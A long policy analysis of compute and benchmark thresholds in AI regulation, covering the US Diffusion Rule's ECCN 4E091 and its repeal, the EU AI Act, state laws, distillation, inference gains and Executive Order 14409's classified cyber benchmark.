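If matching the best open model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ needed no licence. Exporters could ask BIS to classify a model, or classify it themselves once BIS had issued guidance or the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department had issued technical opinions. To give exporters certainty, the note also provided that $C_{\text{open}}$ would not fall when algorithms became more efficient.

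This mechanism meant officials no longer had to keep raising the threshold by hand, as they had under the old computer controls, but it made the threshold depend on other companies' decisions. A developer planning a training run could not know what the threshold would be when the run finished, although any change would be in the developer's favour. A Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing a better model. Officials would also have had to rank open models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" to find $C_{\text{open}}$, so the entry relied on test scores as well as compute.

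The note also had a larger flaw. BIS said it was excluding closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the entry compared models by the number of operations used to train them. Suppose that matching the best open model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations with published methods, and that a closed developer had secret methods three times as efficient. With $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, that developer could build a model that others would need $6 \times 10^{26}$ to match, and could export it without a licence. BIS knew that closed developers had such an advantage, because it gave their proprietary algorithms as one reason their models were ahead.

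### Abandonment and repeal

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The entry remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued that May, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also decided that the department's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

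The repeal came in a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. The Commerce Control List therefore no longer has an entry for AI model weights. The new rule's main controls concern chips and the data centres that use them.

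Gupta and Reddie blame the reversal partly on the choice of parameter. They argue that because the rule defined its target by compute and never specified the harm it was meant to prevent, Commerce could drop it by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, without discussing the risks. Their argument has some merit, but a clearly defined harm does not protect a control from commercial pressure. The United States relaxed its treatment of some large drones in 2020 even though the purpose of the missile thresholds was well understood. A new administration that disliked the Diffusion Rule might have dropped it however BIS had drafted it.

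Because Commerce never enforced 4E091, nobody knows how many license applications it would have produced, how BIS would have checked developers' compute figures, or whether the moving threshold would have worked.

### Compute lines in other laws

The American figure of $10^{26}$ predates the Diffusion Rule. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. Of the laws in the table below, only the Diffusion Rule restricts where a developer may send its weights.

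| Law | Line (operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ | Reports to the US government | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, ECCN 4E091 | $10^{26}$, closed weights only | Export licence | Never enforced; removed November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties began August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Public safety disclosures and incident reports | In effect from January 2026 |
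| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | Published safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |

The US threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report, it will rise from the EU threshold to the US one in about 20 months.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that the model will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its other duties but not from these, so they apply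 to Llama 3.1 405B. 4E091 would have excluded that model both for its size and for its published weights.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. The developer has to make the case, and exceeding the line by a small amount is not in itself a defence. The procedure is still close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, because compute starts the inquiry and evidence about the model can end it. Under 4E091, a developer with a harmless model above the line could only apply for a licence and try to overcome the presumption of denial.

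The Act also lets the Commission designate models below the compute threshold on other grounds, and change the threshold as technology develops. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower figure of $10^{23}$ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer too if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

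California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, counts compute from the initial training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

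New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same revenue test but only 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the main category covered models that both used more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. That version also covered models distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have included some powerful models trained with far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

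## Where training compute and hazard come apart

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because it started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of about a year's progress for the leading models. A rule that ranked the two by training compute would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

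### The same ability for less compute

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach a given ability with less training compute each year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ a year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take $10^{25}$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

Researchers disagree widely about $g$. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises an influential 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues put the fall at about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimates here come from the Machine Intelligence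 Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on how it averages them.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 models | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
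| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | 7 months |

All of these figures are shaky. Ho and colleagues first used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They then calculated how much of the leading models' improvement their extra compute did not explain. Their estimate was about four- or fivefold a year using two of the families and twentyfold using the third, and the full range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

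Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI looked at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, which is often a follower's model. The rate measured this way is more useful for export controls, since the worry is that a second developer will reach a dangerous ability while staying below the threshold. By the two middle estimates, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations when BIS wrote ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 would have fallen below the EU's threshold by the spring of 2026, months before the U.S. government removed the entry.

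Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply to the higher figures that a small laboratory would have seen little of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers retrained old and new model designs side by side. Most of the improvement came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer design and a better balance between model size and data, and both help more as training runs get bigger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale.

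This is more reassuring about small laboratories than about the legal thresholds of $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, where gains that grow with scale should be large. Even at $10^{23}$ operations, the experiments imply a yearly gain of 2.2-fold, which would lower the compute needed for an ability from the higher threshold to the lower one in just under three years. The 2.2-fold estimate is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, because the largest experiments used only about $10^{18}$ operations.

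Another reply is that companies keep their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that this could substantially slow the spread of efficiency gains to smaller developers. Secrecy would help an export control by slowing foreign rivals, but it would not restrain the company that has the secret.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student gets worked answers, and sometimes the reasoning behind them, rather than having to learn the same skill from raw text. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations to train would take $3 \times 10^{24}$. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, though, and its ratio may not hold for large models.

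In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

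Training on that much text takes very little compute. By the formula $C \approx 6ND$, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train on 10 billion tokens, which is less than a ten-thousandth of $10^{26}$. The counting rule in 4E091 probably wouldn't have applied either, since 10 billion tokens would be 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set, and the rule started at 10% from a single model. The advisory also lists more than a dozen American models that Moonshot drew on, so the share from any one of them would have been even smaller.

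Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that one unnamed US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American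 companies also use.

The advisory is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale and weaker evidence of how much it achieved. Some of its details are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and R1 came out that January. (The agencies may mean later versions.) A proper measurement would compare two copies of a model, one trained with the distilled data and one without, as Moonshot did when it removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The small number of tokens is also a reason to doubt the strongest claims. A student model still needs broad training from another source, and Moonshot had to train a model with nearly three trillion weights.

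Defenders of the threshold can answer that every distilled model needs a teacher, which will usually be above the threshold. The teacher's developer can watch for suspicious patterns of use, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. These measures may well work better than counting operations. But they control access to the teacher and do not fix the threshold, because the student's training compute still understates what it can do.

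### Compute spent after training

Users can get more ability out of a finished model by letting it reason longer before it answers, or by having it write many answers and then picking or combining the best. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this improvement "inference gain". In one of its examples, researchers had a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion weights repeatedly merge its own attempts, and it performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

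This extra computation is tiny compared with training. Llama 3.1 405B takes about two operations per weight, or $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ operations, to generate each token. A thousand attempts at a hard problem, at 10,000 tokens each, would take about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly a five-millionth of what Meta used to train the model. Someone can therefore multiply the effort on one target a thousandfold at modest cost.

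Existing compute thresholds do not count inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked 2023 US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability which needs $10^{26}$ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only $10^{24}$ with heavy inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the true ratio surely varies by task. Extra attempts help most where the user can easily check the result. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, whereas someone designing a pathogen has no quick test of success.

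Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that inference and other enhancements improve all models, and that some of them improve large models most. In 2024 they did not expect a small model to overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. If that is right, compute still ranks models in roughly the right order, and officials can allow for later improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. But the Qwen3 result shows that the order can change on particular tasks. Goemans and colleagues add that inference can replace training only "within limits", and that it did little for models built before developers used reinforcement learning to train models to use long chains of reasoning.

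Regulating inference instead would also be difficult. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running the model on its own computers, which is the most important case for export controls.

### Post-training, tools and restricted assets

The large gap between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's hacking test came from post-training. Laws that count reinforcement learning, such as California's, would add the operations Moonshot used for this to the total, but would treat an operation used on security exercises the same as one used on poetry. Post-training has also produced large gains outside hacking. According to Epoch AI, the reasoning models that resulted from heavier post-training were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer.

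Other people can also improve a model without retraining it. Goemans and colleagues use "systems gain" for improvements from narrow fine-tuning and from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a debugger and a code browser, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Once somebody works out how to build such a system, the method can spread freely even if the model's weights never leave the developer's servers.

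Their third category, "asset gain", covers resources the model's developer never had, such as classified data, specialised equipment or a government's own experts. An intelligence agency might pair a model with its private collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. On the tasks that data covered, a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations would then match one trained with $10^{26}$.

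Asset gain would be a minor problem for a consumer-safety law, because few actors hold assets of this kind. It is a bigger problem for export controls, which exist largely because of foreign governments and their weapons programmes. Fast computers posed the same problem, because their value to a nuclear weapons programme depended on the programme's test data. An exporting government can't measure asset gain before it grants a licence, because it doesn't have the buyer's data.

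Goemans and colleagues still think the underlying model matters. Most systems that people build on top of models do not extend what AI can do, and the most complex ones may gain most from a strong model. They want controls on models to continue alongside controls on systems, companies and cloud services. This gives regulators reasonable grounds for using training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but weak grounds for using it to decide whether a finished model may be exported. If developers succeed in building models that keep learning while in use, those models will also have no final training compute total to report on an export application.

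### Models built for one field

Some dangerous models need little training compute because they do only one thing. The US order of October 2023 accounted for this in biology by setting a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, compared with $10^{26}$ for models in general. The lower threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order, and 4E091 had no equivalent.

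Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the compute threshold for biological models made sense. They cite an estimate that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many research groups. Data quality matters much more to these tools than to general-purpose models, and researchers had published little on whether more compute reliably improves them. As of July 2024, one biological model had an estimated training compute above $10^{23}$ operations.

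Later models went well past the biological threshold. The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. They trained its largest version, which has 40 billion weights, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives roughly $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold and about a forty-fifth of the general one.

The evidence that specialised models pose some hazard comes mostly from computational experiments. In 2022 the American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that it had changed its drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. In under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that freely available protein-design tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by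 DNA suppliers often missed them. The researchers then helped to repair the software. Neither team made the substances, so neither knows how many would have worked.

The strongest laboratory result concerns harmless viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford described whole virus genomes that Evo models had designed. The team built and tested about 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. Evo's developers had excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the original training data. The experiment shows that a model trained with far fewer than $10^{26}$ operations can design a functioning virus, but not that someone without a laboratory and years of training could use such a model to cause an epidemic.

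Military models can be even smaller. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of weights, on computers about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training models to identify the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a system trained on particular kinds of data might score poorly on tests of general ability but still be dangerous in one field.

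Defenders can reasonably say that a threshold for general-purpose models was never meant to cover specialized ones. Officials can write separate entries for specialized models, which fit an ordinary control list better than chatbots do. The developer of a model that finds radars on warships will have documented that purpose, which gives officials evidence for applying the "specially designed" test. Biology models are harder to control this way because the same model serves both vaccine and weapons research, and because academic groups often publish the weights, which puts them outside most export controls.

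### How many models the lines catch

The gaps described so far let dangerous models through, but a compute line can also catch harmless ones, and it catches more every year as large training runs become common. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above $10^{26}$ operations. Only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed $10^{25}$, though outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others above that line. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above $10^{25}$, and its estimates put a few, including xAI's Grok 3, above $10^{26}$. That spring, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's line of $10^{25}$, and between 45 and 148 would exceed the American line of $10^{26}$.

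These are estimates, since many developers keep their training compute secret. The number of hazardous models among them is even less certain, because nobody has put them all through the same tests. Cyberattack tests give a rough indication. At the end of 2025, well over 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complex cyberattacks. The threshold therefore covered dozens of models before any was known to succeed at such attacks. Some of them may have been hazardous in other ways, such as by helping a novice with biology, and a test that every model fails gives little evidence about their ability to carry out simpler attacks.

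Wrongly flagging a harmless model does little damage under the EU's rules, where 30 unnecessary evaluations are acceptable if they give early warning of one dangerous model. Under 4E091's presumption of denial, a few dozen such mistakes would have blocked much of a legitimate export trade.

### Moving the line

The standard answer to most of these problems is that governments can update the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing it at least every couple of months, but it is hard to decide whether to raise or lower it.

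To keep the compute threshold at a fixed level of danger, officials must lower it as fast as efficiency improves. The table starts from a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate would cost $70 million, and assumes that computation per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years.

| Years later | Line if compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Cost of a run at that line | Line if it falls 10-fold a year | Cost of a run at that line |
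|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{26}$ | $70 million | $10^{26}$ | $70 million |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $17 million | $10^{25}$ | $5 million |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $4 million | $10^{24}$ | $360,000 |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $1 million | $10^{23}$ | $26,000 |

At the slower rate, the rule would apply to ordinary start-ups within three years. At the faster rate, it would apply to university departments in two years and keen amateurs in three. By then the threshold would be $10^{23}$, which the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough.

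Officials also don't know how fast to lower the compute threshold. Under Epoch AI's 80% range for efficiency gains, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would need to fall to somewhere between $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ and $4 \times 10^{22}$ after two years. Some researchers would rather measure "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed way to calculate it and developers would have to reveal more of their secrets.

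Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. One version would tie it to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to cover about 15 new models a year. But if the largest runs grow fourfold a year, today's largest model will fall below the threshold in about 20 months, and its weights will be just as capable as before. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a developer could then match it with about a twentieth of the original compute, which would be far below the threshold. The computer controls of the 1990s had the same weakness, since an engineer could still design a fighter aircraft on a machine that the United States had long since stopped controlling.

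Raising the compute threshold is safe only if the old abilities have become less dangerous. Heim and Koessler note that this can happen as officials learn which models are harmless and society gets better at defending itself. It is most plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix software flaws, although hospitals and small firms are often slow to install the fixes. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software.

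For some harms, no compute threshold would work. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed to run campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for any of them. Puri also measured some ordinary work, including protein prediction, call-centre transcription, spam filtering and training recommendation systems, and each job needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. The study measured the computing power needed to run these workloads, not to train the models, and models this small have not been proven good enough for every campaign. But where harmless uses need more compute than harmful ones, any limit low enough to block the harmful uses would block the harmless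 ones first.

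## Benchmark scores as the threshold

Officials could avoid many of the problems with training compute thresholds by using a benchmark score instead. A score measures what a finished model does, so it reflects better algorithms, distilled data and more post-training without anyone having to count operations.

Two models from 2024 show that a model trained with less compute can score higher on benchmarks. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The EU's compute threshold covers Llama but not V3. Yet V3 did better on all four benchmarks that Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) ran on both models in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*.

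The EU and the United States have given test scores a role in official policy. The EU has published its criteria but no cut-off. The United States has a classified cut-off for hacking ability.

### The EU's criteria

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the law as it stood in July 2026. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with "indicators and benchmarks". Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that the model has them. The Commission can designate an equivalent model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

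The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act when making such a designation. Three concern what went into the model: its number of parameters, its training data and its training compute. The others are the types of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The benchmark criterion also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Only the criterion on reach includes a numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria, so a high benchmark score is evidence for a designation but does not settle it.

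The Act's standard for a high score is also relative. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the recital, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's research centre to show how a regulator could turn this definition into a number. They tested 33 models on MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten answer choices), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result was

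$$S = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,L + 1.98\,H - 5.25$$

Here $M$, $G$, $L$ and $H$ are the scores on the four tests in the order above. This single number accounted for 69% of the variation between models. After adjusting for the spread of scores on each test, the four weights were nearly equal, so a plain average would have worked almost as well.

The regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gave a cut-off of 0.99. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, so the rule would have covered V3 and not Llama, the reverse of the compute rule. To save money, a developer could skip the remaining tests if its model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

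This is a practical way to measure general ability, as the Act's definition requires. An export control needs a more specific measure, and none of the four tests involves hacking or weapons. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study, proposes a dual trigger that combines a measure of general capability with benchmarks for particular risks such as cyberattacks. It describes the current risk benchmarks as still in development.

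The Commission has been slow to take this up. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the compute threshold either, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission) reports that in late November the scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, was still working out the scope of its first work on evaluations.

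Procedures for evaluating models are more developed than benchmark score thresholds. The European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), a regulation in force since August, sets rules for how the Commission evaluates models and chooses independent experts to help.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.

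The same section called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The two can then choose those partners together to improve the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days.

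The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. So the cyber threshold is not an export control, and a model above it can still go abroad. But WSGR Data Advisor points out that the disclaimer does not mention export controls, and considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. (Ten days after signing the order, the government did impose a licence requirement on two named Claude models, by a separate route.)

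The order is more like a control list than it may seem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares covered frontier models to the dual-use sensors and lasers on the Wassenaar list, because the government wants early oversight of both. Unlike a developer of these models, however, a laser exporter can look up the relevant entry on the list.

### The August framework

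The White House said in early August that the framework was complete, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. Various officials conduct the review rather than a single office. During the 30 days, the government limits which employees can use the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs who has access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which makes sense because a model's abilities can change a great deal in post-training.

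This definition differs from the order's in two ways. The order's threshold concerns hacking, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons or anything else officials worry about. The framework also covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release, while the order had no such limit.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving Chinese models out of the framework, which depends on cooperation that Chinese developers have no reason to give. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The government has other tools for these models, such as restricting their use by American companies.

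The argument is weaker for American open-weight models. Review before release matters most for a model whose weights nobody can recall. Under the framework as Axios describes it, an American company could train a model that scored above the NSA's threshold and publish the weights without the government testing it first. A rule meant to track hacking ability would treat two models with the same score differently.

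### Secrecy and its critics

The order does not explain why the benchmarking should be classified, but there are good reasons to keep at least part of it secret. Realistic hacking tasks may involve flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing them would help attackers. Developers can also train a model on questions they have seen. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators use hidden test sets for this reason, even though they want the main benchmarks to be public.

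These are better reasons for keeping the questions secret than the standard. Medical boards keep their exam questions secret but tell candidates what the exam covers and how well they must do. A secret threshold makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but it also keeps them from knowing whether the rule will apply to a model they are planning.

On the unclassified part of the scheme, a White House official told Axios that the government does not have to "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, although the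 order disclaims any licensing requirement.

WSGR Data Advisor raises practical objections to the order, which does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies share results only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for answering a developer's question. A developer that disagrees with a designation has little basis for challenging it, because the evidence is classified and the standard is undefined.

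The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These non-profit centres already do classified work for the government, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners.

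This would be an improvement, since a second team running the same tests would find errors that the first had missed. It would do less for independence from the government, because the research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. It also would not help a developer that wants to know the threshold in advance, because the assessors would be bound by the same secrecy.

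For now, these defects do limited harm. The scheme is voluntary, only a few companies build models near the threshold, and each of them can ask the NSA. A wrong designation delays a developer by about a month. But a secret parameter would not work on an export control list, where exporters classify their own products and can be fined for getting it wrong. Other countries also could not adopt it unless the United States disclosed it to them.

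### Sampling error

A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so a score is only an estimate of how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least 50 tasks out of 100, and a certain model's true success rate is 48%. If the tasks are independent, the number it solves, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, and

$$P(X \ge 50) = \sum_{k=50}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.48^{k}\, 0.52^{100-k} \approx 0.38$$

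So the rule would cover this model about 38% of the time, although its true rate is below the line. A model with a true rate of 52% would escape about 31% of the time. Longer tests reduce both errors, but slowly:

| Tasks in the test | 48% model reaches the cut-off | 52% model falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 31% |
| 400 | 23% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 10% |

Tests of serious hacking or programming tend to have few tasks because each one is expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A score near 50% would then have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

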